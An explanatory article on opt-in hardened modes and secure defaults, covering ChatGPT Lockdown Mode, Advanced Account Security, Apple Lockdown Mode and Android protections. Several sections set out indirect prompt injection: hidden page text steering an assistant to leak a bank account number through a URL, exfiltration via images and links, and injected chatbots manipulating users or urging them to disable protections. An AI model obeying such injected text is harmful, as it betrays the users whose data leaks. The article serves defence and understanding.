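# Opt-in hardened modes and secure defaults in AI products

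## What is a hardened mode, and what is a secure default?

A hardened mode is a setting that removes or limits a product's features so that an attacker has fewer ways to get in or to get data out. A secure default is a protection that is on for every user unless someone turns it off. Apple's Lockdown Mode for iPhones and the setting of the same name in OpenAI's ChatGPT are both hardened modes, and they stay off until someone turns them on. People notice secure defaults less because they don't have to do anything to get them. For example, ChatGPT checks a web address before automatically loading it, and most users have probably never heard of this check.

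"Hardened" describes what a setting does to the product, and "default" describes who gets it, so a company could ship a hardened mode to everybody. OpenAI chose not to do this with Lockdown Mode, which *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as unnecessary for most users. The usual arrangement is a milder set of protections for everyone and a strict one for people who opt in. Whether this division is sensible depends largely on how the attacks work.

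### How a web page can steal an email

An AI assistant that can read its user's email and open web pages is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, as well as answering. A user might ask it to summarise a page about holiday flats. The page's owner may have hidden instructions for AI systems on the page, in white text on a white background, telling them to find the newest message from the reader's bank and then open a certain web address with the account number added to the end. The assistant's software copies all the page's text into the same input as the user's request, and a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) processes everything together. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the assistant searches the mailbox, opens the address, and still gives the user a good summary of the page.

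The hidden lines are a prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, contains instructions that the system then follows. The loss of the account number is data exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. The site's owner can therefore get whatever the assistant writes into the address without breaking into anything. Loading an embedded image has the same effect and can happen in the background.

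Security researchers often call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the AI system will find it and never talks to the system directly. The user is the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complained that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for someone else.

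Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a "parameterised query", which marks the typed text as data so that the database engine never treats it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the user's request and the contents of the page. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or put markers around the page's text, but neither measure makes the model enforce that boundary. David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

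Researchers have carried out attacks much like the one on the holiday-flats page. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) planted text that made Microsoft's Bing Chat coax users into giving their real names. If a user did not comply, the chatbot could ask again later in the conversation. In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a Reddit comment. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, followed the instructions when the user asked for a summary of the page, which gave the attackers enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports similar results from an audit that helped Perplexity. The firm found four techniques that could each send a user's Gmail messages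 to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a hostile page. Criminals are now developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

### Three conditions for theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the standard account of when this sort of theft is possible. An agent has to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text an attacker could have written), and a way to send data out. The assistant in the example has all three, in the mailbox, the web page and the power to open an address. Take away any one and the theft fails:

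- Without access to the mailbox, the assistant may still follow the hidden lines, but it has no account number to send.
- Without exposure to untrusted content, the hidden lines never reach the model. The assistant could work only on mail from people the user trusts, say, and leave the open web alone.
- Without a way out, the assistant can read the page and find the account number, and then has nowhere to put it.

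Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it and approve what it does. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that involves no theft, such as sending phishing messages to the user's friends.

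The third condition is usually the best one to restrict. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the ways out by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. An email assistant has to read email, for example, but it can do without loading pictures from unknown servers. Closing the ways out is still fiddly. Microsoft (2025) lists images, clickable links and the agent's own tools among the routes, along with covert channels, where an outsider learns something from whether the agent used a tool. Closing the exits also leaves the injection in place, so the hidden lines on the holiday-flats page could still make the summary false, for example by inventing glowing reviews.

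### From always on to opt-in

A company that has built a protection must also decide who gets it. An opt-in protection is off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out protection is on until the user turns it off. AI companies also use several other arrangements.

- Always on, with no switch. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could leak data through the loading of an image, Microsoft blocked the technique outright.
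- On, with opt-out. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets network access only when a developer grants it, on a settings screen that carries an "Elevated Risk" label. Granting it is a loosening, which means turning off or weakening a protection that was on by default.
- Active choice, a design with no default, in which the user must pick an option before going on. ChatGPT comes close when it cannot verify a link and asks the user whether to open it. A purer case would be a set-up screen that made every new user pick a security level, with nothing ticked in advance.
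- Off, with opt-in. The owner of a personal ChatGPT account can turn on Lockdown Mode in the security settings.
- Assigned by an administrator. In a company's ChatGPT workspace, an administrator can put members in a Lockdown Mode role, and according to the help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, only a workspace owner can take them out of it.
- Required for a chosen group. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obliges business customers that serve minors to apply additional safeguards.

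The order roughly follows how many people each protection reaches, from everyone to a few, rather than how strong it is. An employee whose administrator has assigned a hardened mode is more restricted than a developer who can turn off a secure default with one click. No single vendor's default covers a combination of tools from different makers. Willison points out that people now connect such tools to one assistant, and can create the three conditions for theft from parts that are harmless on their own.

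### What a protection costs, and how far it can be trusted

Some protections, such as OpenAI's check on web addresses, barely affect the user. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations crawls the public web and keeps an index of the addresses it finds. When ChatGPT is about to load an address by itself, the software checks the index. An address already there is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so it loads. The address in the holiday-flats attack ends in the user's account number and would almost certainly not be in the index, so the system would either look for another source or show the user a warning. OpenAI considered a simpler list of trusted sites but judged it inadequate, because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one and because a strict list would produce constant false alarms, which people learn to click through.

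A hardened mode requires users to give up more than a secure default does. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off entire features, including the one that lets ChatGPT act as an agent. The capability cost of a protection is the features, task success, time or attention that it takes from the user. Attention counts because many safeguards work by asking the user for permission. An assistant that asks before sending each message keeps all its features but is tiresome to use. It may also not be very safe, because, as Meta concedes, a user can confirm a warning blindly.

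Protections also differ in what enforces them. A deterministic restriction is a limit that ordinary software enforces, whatever the AI model outputs. If the software will not load an address outside the index, no wording on a web page can change that. Other safeguards are probabilistic and rely on a model's judgement, such as training the model to ignore injected instructions or using a second model to scan incoming text for attacks. According to Microsoft, a deterministic defence can ensure that a particular attack fails, while a probabilistic one makes success less likely. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but nobody yet has a deterministic way to recognise a prompt injection, and the company uses both kinds.

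Prompt injections are hard to recognise partly because they no longer look like attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one from 2025 that reads like a routine office email about restructuring, but includes a remark that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to fetch and submit an employee's details. It worked half the time in testing. Filter vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends twenty differently worded emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

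The judgement of models has improved a lot, however. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that a persistent automated attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against the browser agent with its safeguards on, and called even 1% a "meaningful risk". For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The rate was 3.7% without two extra layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Zero is an excellent result but not a guarantee. Even if the scenarios were 129 independent draws from the attacks that real users face, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty, and real attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Anthropic is confident enough in this approach that, as Willison reports,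 it has made the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code the default on several paid plans.

Deterministic restrictions cover only the routes their designers thought to close. OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode stops all exfiltration, and warns that connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques may still let data out. But a closed route stays closed however cleverly an attacker words a prompt, which makes these restrictions attractive for people whom skilled attackers target.

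It also makes their absence from the standard product awkward. When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June 2026, Willison welcomed it and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal their data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that the mode is not meant for everyone, and that losing features is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. Willison and Stuckey can both be right. There is little reason to make users ask for a protection that has almost no drawbacks, like the address check. But most users will not want a protection on by default if it removes half of what they use the product for. Many protections fall between these extremes, and it is much less clear which of them a company should turn on for everyone and which it should leave optional.

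## How have hardened modes on phones worked in practice?

Phone makers had to decide which protections to leave optional several years before AI companies did. Apple announced Lockdown Mode in July 2022 and released it that September as part of iOS 16, the iPhone's operating system. Apple built it in response to mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell to governments. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group. Pegasus can infect a phone through a "zero-click" attack, in which the victim doesn't have to open or tap anything. Its operators targeted the fiancée and other associates of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi shortly before and after his murder in 2018.

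Access Now's *Apple Lockdown Mode*, a guide from a digital-rights group that runs a security helpline, warns that people who follow good advice and install every update can still lose control of their phones to such attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Lockdown Mode removes features that are likely to contain such flaws. If Messages never opens Word documents, an attacker who sends one can't exploit a flaw in the code that displays them.

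### What Lockdown Mode blocks, and why

A phone processes some messages as soon as they arrive, before the owner has looked at them, and zero-click attacks can exploit flaws in the code that does this. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments in the Messages app, other than certain images, videos and audio, and turns off links and link previews.

Attackers can also get in through web pages, which run programs on the visitor's device. Browsers normally speed up JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, by translating it into machine code while the page is running. This "just-in-time compilation" writes new code into memory and then executes it, which is also what an attacker wants to do. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* explains that Lockdown Mode turns it off. According to Access Now, the browser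 also loses WebGL (3D graphics), WebRTC (live audio and video) and support for some file formats. Many pages load more slowly and a few break, so users can exempt sites they trust.

Lockdown Mode blocks incoming FaceTime calls unless the user has called that person in the past 30 days. It also blocks invitations to Apple services from anyone the user has not previously invited. One Pegasus attack, PWNYOURHOME, worked through one of these services, HomeKit, which controls household devices. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller et al., 2026) reports, drawing on earlier technical analyses, that the mode can both stop this attack and reveal it.

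An iPhone in Lockdown Mode connects to a computer or accessory only while it is unlocked. This hinders the forensic tools that police plug into phones to copy their contents. The phone also stops joining unsecured Wi-Fi networks automatically, because whoever controls such a network may be able to redirect a browser to a hostile page. It stops using 2G, an old mobile standard in which phones do not check that a mast belongs to a real network, so an attacker can impersonate one. Apple added the Wi-Fi and 2G limits in iOS 17, a year after the mode's original release.

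The last big restriction is on configuration profiles, the files of settings that employers and schools use to manage phones. A hostile profile could send a phone's traffic through an attacker's server, so the mode blocks new profiles and new enrolment in device management. But if a phone was enrolled before the mode was turned on, its administrators can still install profiles on it.

Ordinary phone calls, plain text messages and emergency calls work as before. Messaging apps from other companies, such as Signal, also do, because the restrictions fall almost entirely on Apple's own apps and its browser engine. Mader and colleagues concluded that Apple focused on its own apps because they have permissions that outside apps lack, which makes them more valuable to an attacker.

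To turn on Lockdown Mode, an iPhone user goes to the bottom of the Privacy & Security settings, scrolls through an explanation, confirms the choice, enters a passcode and restarts the phone. The user must turn it on separately on each iPhone, iPad and Mac, though Apple prompts them to do so and a paired Apple Watch switches automatically. Nearly all the restrictions can only be turned on together.

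Apple says the mode is for "the very few individuals" whom sophisticated attackers might target personally because of their identity or work, and that most people never face such attacks. Ron Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, praised Apple for setting an example to other technology platforms (Fortune, 2022). After a series of web attacks on iPhones, Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* later suggested the mode to people who could not update their devices, regardless of their identity or work.

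### Has spyware ever beaten it?

In March 2026 Apple told the news site TechCrunch that it was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. The headline of MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) goes further, since Apple can only speak for attacks it knows about. Independent investigators have not found one either. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of spyware compromising an iPhone while the mode was on. None of the many iPhone infections that Citizen Lab has documented involves a bypass of the mode.

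The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the people under attack were using Lockdown Mode, which nobody outside Apple knows. Suppose investigators had found 200 infected iPhones and the mode gave no protection at all. If one target in a hundred had it switched on, there would still be a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 phones was in the mode. If only one in a thousand had it on, the chance would be 82%. A clean record would be strong evidence only if use was fairly common among targets, say one in ten. But Mader and colleagues suspected low adoption, and their interviews with democracy activists for a separate project suggested that people at risk may not know the mode exists.

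Attackers may also avoid phones that use a hardened mode. Google researchers found spyware that checked for Lockdown Mode and stopped if it was on, apparently to avoid leaving traces that could expose the operation. This protects the phone's owner, but it is little evidence of whether the mode would have blocked the attack. Websites can easily detect the mode because some web technologies are missing, and Access Now worries that attackers who notice this may target other companies' apps instead.

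Attacks that reached phones in Lockdown Mode are better evidence of how well it works than the absence of known breaches. According to MacRumors, Citizen Lab has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked spyware, one involving Pegasus and the other its rival Predator. That is a small number, but these were real tools from well-funded companies. It is unclear whether the mode would stop other attacks. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, for instance, had not reached a firm conclusion about the flaws used in Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that came to light in 2023. The mode should be on before an infection, because the security company Jamf has shown that malware can make a phone appear to be in Lockdown Mode without any of the protection.

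The most direct challenge to Lockdown Mode came in November 2026, when Calif, a team of security researchers, posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with the mode on. In the video, the user accepts a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file-sharing system, and the phone is jailbroken, meaning that Apple's usual limits on software no longer apply. The jailbreak survives an update to a newer iOS version. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, notes that the team includes Stefan Esser, a German security researcher.

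Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, is probably premature in calling the video the first confirmation that the mode can fail. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), Calif had published no technical details by November 8 and Apple had not responded. The same article reports a suspicion that the phone was already jailbroken when the recording began. If the attack is real, it requires the user to accept a file, so it is not one of the zero-click attacks that the mode mainly addresses. Nor would it contradict Apple's statement, which was about commercial spyware used by governments. It would, however, show a route that the designers left open, since Lockdown Mode blocks PDFs in Messages but this one arrived by AirDrop.

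### The reporter's phone

In January 2026, FBI agents investigating leaks of classified information searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her devices. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone* reported from court records that the agents could not get into her phone. Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* quotes the government's explanation: "Because the iPhone was in Lockdown mode, CART could not extract that device." CART, the Computer Analysis Response Team, does the FBI's forensic work.

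Shelton, in *The FBI tried to break into a reporter’s phone*, points out that extraction tools usually connect by USB, and that Lockdown Mode restricts such connections while the phone is locked. This would explain why the extraction failed. The failure is more striking because agents found the phone switched on and charging, according to the government, as quoted in iDrop News' *The iPhone’s Lockdown Mode Just Passed a Significant Real-World Test*. A phone that has been unlocked since its last restart is generally easier to extract data from than one that has not, because it keeps some of its encryption keys in memory.

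Even so, Mader and colleagues caution that nobody can conclusively credit Lockdown Mode with the result. The FBI did not have an identical phone with the same passcode and the mode off, so there is no way to tell how much the ordinary iPhone protections contributed. The government's account also comes from a filing opposing the return of Natanson's property, not from a technical report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that a judge ordered the government to preserve the material without reviewing it, and the order stopped further efforts to get into the devices. 404 Media qualified its own verdict on the mode's success with "at least for now".

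The case suggests that a hardened mode can be useful against attacks its maker did not have in mind. Apple promotes Lockdown Mode as a defence against remote spyware, but here the police had the locked phone itself.

### Three months in Lockdown Mode

Mader and colleagues found no earlier academic work on what Lockdown Mode is like to use. They chose autoethnography, in which researchers systematically record and analyse their own experience. Benedikt Mader practised keeping a journal for a month on an Android phone, spent another month with an ordinary iPhone, and then used Lockdown Mode full-time for three months in 2023. In those three months he collected 203 journal entries and 84 screenshots, which the team discussed every week. They decided against recruiting activists or journalists, partly because taking part might have put them in danger.

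The mode made little difference on most days, and early on Mader wrote that it "could as well not be active". Occasionally, though, something important stopped working. During a hike, the map of the route disappeared from a website, and a friend had to navigate. Mader could have exempted the site but was put off by a warning about increased risk, as someone with real enemies presumably would be too. Messages did not open PDF or Word files and hid their names, so Mader could not judge whether a file mattered. The mode allowed no exception for a single file or sender, so reading a document in Messages required turning off the entire mode. Mader doubted that people who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on.

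Apple's list left out some of the restrictions, such as a block on other people sharing their destination in Maps or their contact details. Yet the phone still sent out Mader's own name and photo automatically, which could reveal the real name of an activist who uses an alias. Messages also switched a conversation with a friend to SMS, which is not end-to-end encrypted, without a clear warning. Mader had expected a mode called Lockdown to prevent both, but it mostly defends against technical attacks and does little about information that users reveal themselves.

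The team took some time to work this out because Apple does not say who the likely attackers are, what they can do, or how each restriction helps against them. This vagueness causes practical problems. When an attempt to buy a transit ticket failed, Mader suspected Lockdown Mode and only later learned that the app was at fault. An at-risk user (someone more likely than most to be attacked, or likely to be hurt more by an attack) has the harder problem of deciding whether to turn the mode on and what other precautions to take.

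The notifications did not help either, because nearly all of them concerned harmless events. After Mader joined an iCloud family group, the phone repeatedly displayed a message that it would not share Screen Time data with the group, and the message could not be silenced. More notices appeared whenever another iPhone user's call or text triggered an attempt to share contact details. PWNYOURHOME shows that Lockdown Mode can sometimes expose a real attack, but someone who has dismissed dozens of pointless notices may well dismiss a real warning too.

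Mader and colleagues compared the mode with a published set of design principles for technology that at-risk people use, and found that it did well on only one, support for older devices. This is harsh, since some of the principles, such as private spaces on shared devices, have little to do with spyware. The evidence is also limited because it comes from one person's diary. Mader is a computer scientist whom no government was likely to be hacking, and the team admits that rare frustrations may have been more memorable than uneventful days. The study covers iOS 16 and 17, and Apple has released several versions since. Some of the observations, such as the missing exception for a single file, are facts about the software and don't depend much on who reported them. But the study can't show whether a journalist under real threat would put up with these limitations.

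Other reviewers were happier with the mode. The YouTube channel Techlore used it for two months, found very little friction and recommended it to anyone who cares about security and privacy. The journalist Lily Hay Newman thought it took some getting used to, but called it "a workable alternative to throwing your phone in the ocean" for people who need it. Shelton, who advises journalists on security, says that an iPhone in the mode mostly behaves like any other and encourages readers to try it. Access Now considers it suitable for people who may face sophisticated attacks, but notes that many people who call its helpline cannot afford an iPhone. Mader also went long stretches without incident, and the reviewers differ mostly in how much weight they give to the bad moments.

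The most justified complaint seems to be that users can't control most of the restrictions separately. Some restrictions are far more disruptive than others. Most people with good mobile coverage would never notice the loss of 2G, which is one of the few things a user can switch back on separately, while a lawyer who receives contracts through Messages would have trouble on the first day. Because one switch controls almost everything, that lawyer is likely to go without the less disruptive protections too. However, a single switch gives people the full set of protections without asking them to understand each one, and every exception is a possible way in for an attacker. Mader and colleagues do not settle whether Apple should turn the whole mode on for everyone, which would protect at-risk people who have never heard of it but inconvenience everyone else.

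### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google has two hardened modes with confusingly similar names. The Advanced Protection Program, which dates from 2017, protects a Google account rather than a device, so it would not stop Pegasus from infecting a phone. Members sign in with a passkey or a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Lockdown Mode does not protect a user who types a password into a fake login page. Google also limits which outside apps can read members' Gmail and Drive files, checks their downloads more strictly and demands more proof of identity from anyone trying to recover the account. In exchange, members lose some connected apps, and recovery is slower if they lock themselves out.

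Android's Advanced Protection, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, is the closer equivalent of Lockdown Mode. Like Apple's mode, it turns off 2G, limits USB connections while the phone is locked and disables the part of the browser that speeds up JavaScript. It also blocks apps from unknown sources, which is the biggest sacrifice for some Android users, and restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days, which makes its data harder to extract. Because it also protects against theft and scam calls, it is useful to many people who are not targets of spyware. At launch, Google also promised an encrypted log that an expert could later search for signs of a break-in. Lockdown Mode had nothing comparable when Mader tested it.

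WhatsApp's strict account settings, which Meta announced in January 2026, provide some of the protections that Apple's mode leaves to other companies. With one switch, WhatsApp blocks attachments and media from people outside the user's contacts, silences calls from unknown numbers and turns off link previews. It also turns on two-step verification and restricts who can see the user's profile details or add the user to groups. The main drawback is that strangers have a harder time reaching the user, which may be a bigger problem than slow web pages for a journalist who relies on tips from people she has never met.

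## How do the hardened modes in AI products work?

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shares its name with Apple's, but it restricts how data can get out, while hardened modes on phones mostly restrict how attackers can get in. OpenAI assumes that hostile text will sometimes reach the model, and built the mode to block the last step of a theft, which is sending private data to the attacker's server.

OpenAI announced the mode on February 13, 2026, for its enterprise plan and for the editions of ChatGPT aimed at universities, healthcare organisations and teachers. On June 4 it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, as Willison noted, and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. In February OpenAI had in mind a small group of users, "such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations". By June it was also suggesting the mode for "moments when users are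 willing to trade" features for stricter limits. Someone could turn it on to go through a relative's medical records and turn it off afterwards. Apple's mode is less suited to such temporary use because it requires a restart.

### What each restriction closes

Suppose the user from the holiday-flats example has turned on Lockdown Mode, uploads a bank statement to a chat, and then asks ChatGPT to summarise the same hostile page. ChatGPT can't visit the site. It can only read a cached copy that OpenAI stored earlier, which may be out of date or missing. If the copy contains the hidden lines, the model reads them and may try to follow them by opening an address with the account number at the end. But no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the owner of the site receives nothing.

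This is stricter than the address check that every ChatGPT user gets. With only that check, someone who owns many pages in the public index could in principle learn something from which of them an assistant visits. Lockdown Mode prevents this because the assistant doesn't visit the pages.

The other restrictions close the routes that an attacker might try next:

- Web images. Loading a picture can leak data just as opening a page can, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points to this as the reason for the limit on images. ChatGPT stops retrieving images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers, though users can still upload pictures and generate new ones.
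- Deep research. With this feature, ChatGPT reads a large number of websites and writes a long report. It involves a long series of live requests, any of which could carry data out, and Lockdown Mode turns it off.
- Agent mode. Here ChatGPT operates a web browser, so an injected instruction could have it type the account number into a form and press "submit". Lockdown Mode turns this off too.
- Network access for Canvas code. Canvas is a workspace beside the chat in which ChatGPT writes documents and programs, and a program can contact a server by itself. Normally the user can approve this. Lockdown Mode removes the option to approve, so an attacker gains nothing by tricking the user into a careless click.
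- File downloads. ChatGPT can't fetch a file from the web for analysis, because fetching it would mean sending a request to an outside server. It can still analyse files that the user uploads.
- Apps. ChatGPT can connect to services such as email and calendars, and a "write action" is anything it changes there. Sending an email is the plainest example, since whoever receives the email has the data. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections.

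OpenAI gives only a few examples of what the last restriction covers, including ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents, so users may have to try apps to find out which still work. The mode also cannot run alongside Developer Mode, which lets people connect their own tools, according to Mascellino (2026) in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*.

OpenAI's hardened mode restricts browsing and turns off agent mode. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that the data is safe. Browsing is still useful when it is limited to old copies of web pages, but an agent would be of little use if it couldn't send anything to anyone.

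OpenAI was right to warn that data might still get out. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

### What it leaves alone

Lockdown Mode only restricts how data can leave, so a prompt injection in a cached page or an uploaded file still reaches the model and can distort the answer, as OpenAI acknowledges. For some users, a wrong answer is as bad as a leak. For example, a lawyer who asks whether a contract contains unusual clauses could get a false "no" because the other side hid a sentence in the file, even though no data leaked.

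The mode also leaves several settings unchanged. Users can still upload files and share conversations, and OpenAI can still train its models on those conversations unless the user has separately opted out. Anyone who assumes that "lockdown" means general privacy will be mistaken, much as Mader was in expecting Apple's mode to hide a name and photo.

Memory, which lets ChatGPT carry facts from one conversation into another, also stays on in Lockdown Mode. Because a user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, a prompt injection in that chat may be able to reach facts that ChatGPT remembered from a protected conversation. OpenAI does not discuss this case, and a cautious user might want to turn memory off.

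Lockdown Mode blocks the ways data can leave ChatGPT, but it doesn't change Codex's network access. If a developer has already let Codex go online, data can still leave through Codex after the mode is turned on.

OpenAI explains the purpose of its mode more clearly than Apple does. It names one attack, describes the step the mode is meant to block, and lists several things the mode does not change.

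### A personal switch and a workplace role

When the mode is on in a personal account, a "Lockdown Mode" label appears in the box where the user types. Clicking the label lets the user turn the mode off for that chat only.

A ChatGPT user who needs today's train times can get them in one unprotected chat and keep the protection everywhere else. This avoids one of the worst problems Mader had with the iPhone, where opening a single document in Messages meant turning off all the protection. The weakness is that users can loosen the protection in two clicks. A chatbot influenced by injected text, like the one that coaxed users into giving their names, could tell the user that the page won't load properly until Lockdown Mode is off.

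In a company's workspace, an administrator can assign a Lockdown Mode role, whose restrictions add to the existing settings and override them where the two conflict. An employee can't use a feature that Lockdown Mode blocks, even if a second role permits it.

Lockdown Mode makes an exception for apps. It does not automatically disable all of them in a managed workspace because, according to OpenAI, some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. It classes all use of untrusted apps as high risk, along with write actions whose results outsiders might see, and recommends against both. Posting to a public page would fall into this group. OpenAI has no low-risk category, and it classes reading from a trusted app as medium risk, along with write actions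 that only trusted people can see, such as adding a note to a colleague's document.

So the workplace version can be weaker than the personal one, even though employees can't simply leave it. If an administrator allows one badly chosen write action, everyone in the role is again exposed to data leaks, though they may reasonably believe they have the strictest protection OpenAI sells. But the administrator may know the company's systems far better than any one employee does, and a finance team that lost all its apps would probably ask to be taken out of the role within a week.

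### Advanced Account Security

Lockdown Mode does not protect against an attacker who signs in as the user. That person can read old conversations without prompt injection and could presumably turn the mode off. On April 30, 2026, OpenAI launched a second opt-in setting to guard against this attack, known as account takeover. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) suggests the setting for journalists, elected officials, political dissidents, researchers and anyone else who wants the strongest protection. It resembles Google's Advanced Protection Program more than any phone's lockdown mode, since it protects the account and removes no features from the assistant.

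There is a market for these accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* mentions a collection of allegedly stolen login details for 20 million ChatGPT accounts. It also mentions a separate case in which hackers used a compromised AI account to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company. A ChatGPT account may hold years of private questions and be connected to the owner's email and files.

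Thieves can take over an account in several ways, and Advanced Account Security has a measure against each of them.

The simplest way to break into an account is to trick the user into typing a password on a fake login page. The setting turns off sign-in with passwords and with codes sent by email or text message. Users sign in with a passkey or a physical security key instead. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user's device or password manager stores. It only works on the genuine site, so the user has nothing useful to type into a fake one.

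A thief who controls the victim's email or phone number can ask for a recovery message instead, so the setting disables recovery by email and text. To enrol, the user must register at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and save a set of recovery keys. Each recovery key works once, and OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that the account stays locked for 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. OpenAI cites "security" as the reason for the delay, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice if someone else has found the key.

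Attackers may also call the help desk and pretend to be a desperate customer. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) calls this a common way to seize accounts and approves of OpenAI's decision to stop its support staff from restoring access for enrolled users. Staff can explain the options, but they can't reset a password, add a sign-in method or remove the setting. A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may therefore lose the account for good. This is the setting's main drawback, and it differs in kind from Lockdown Mode's. Most enrolled users will notice very little from day to day, but a few could lose everything they kept in the account.

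Finally, malware can copy the token that keeps a browser signed in, which lets the thief skip the login. Enrolled users have shorter sessions, so a stolen token expires sooner, and they receive an email when someone signs in. This helps only partly, because a thief can do a lot before even a short session ends. *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* (James, 2026) describes a different response to the same attack. In September 2026, after malware had apparently collected active Claude sessions from people's computers, Anthropic signed users out without requiring them to opt in.

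Enrolment also stops OpenAI from training its models on the user's conversations, although this has nothing to do with account takeover. OpenAI's reasoning is that people with especially sensitive work may want the exclusion anyway. It is slightly odd that the setting for secure sign-in includes it when Lockdown Mode, the setting about leaking data, does not.

The setting is free, including for people on the free plan, and so are passkeys. Axios reports that the pair of physical keys OpenAI offers with the manufacturer Yubico costs $68, down from $126. Users can't enrol accounts managed by a large organisation. Users can turn the setting off later, which brings back passwords and email recovery.

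### When OpenAI makes it compulsory

From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the most permissive models to enable Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead confirm that their company-wide login resists phishing. Through this programme, OpenAI verifies security professionals and then gives them models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI lists the analysis of malicious software among the permitted uses and, at the highest level of access, the development of working attacks for authorised tests.

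OpenAI has since tightened the rule. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members would also need a passkey stored on a physical device from September 1. OpenAI later gave existing individual members until October 1. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and the requirement applies to its individual members generally. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager no longer satisfies it. Members who turn the setting off can lose their special access and must verify their identity again to reapply. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account.

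The requirement makes sense because an account's owner can't accept a risk on behalf of strangers. A thief who takes over a novelist's account hurts the novelist, but one who takes over an approved penetration tester's account gets a model that is more willing to help break into other people's computers.

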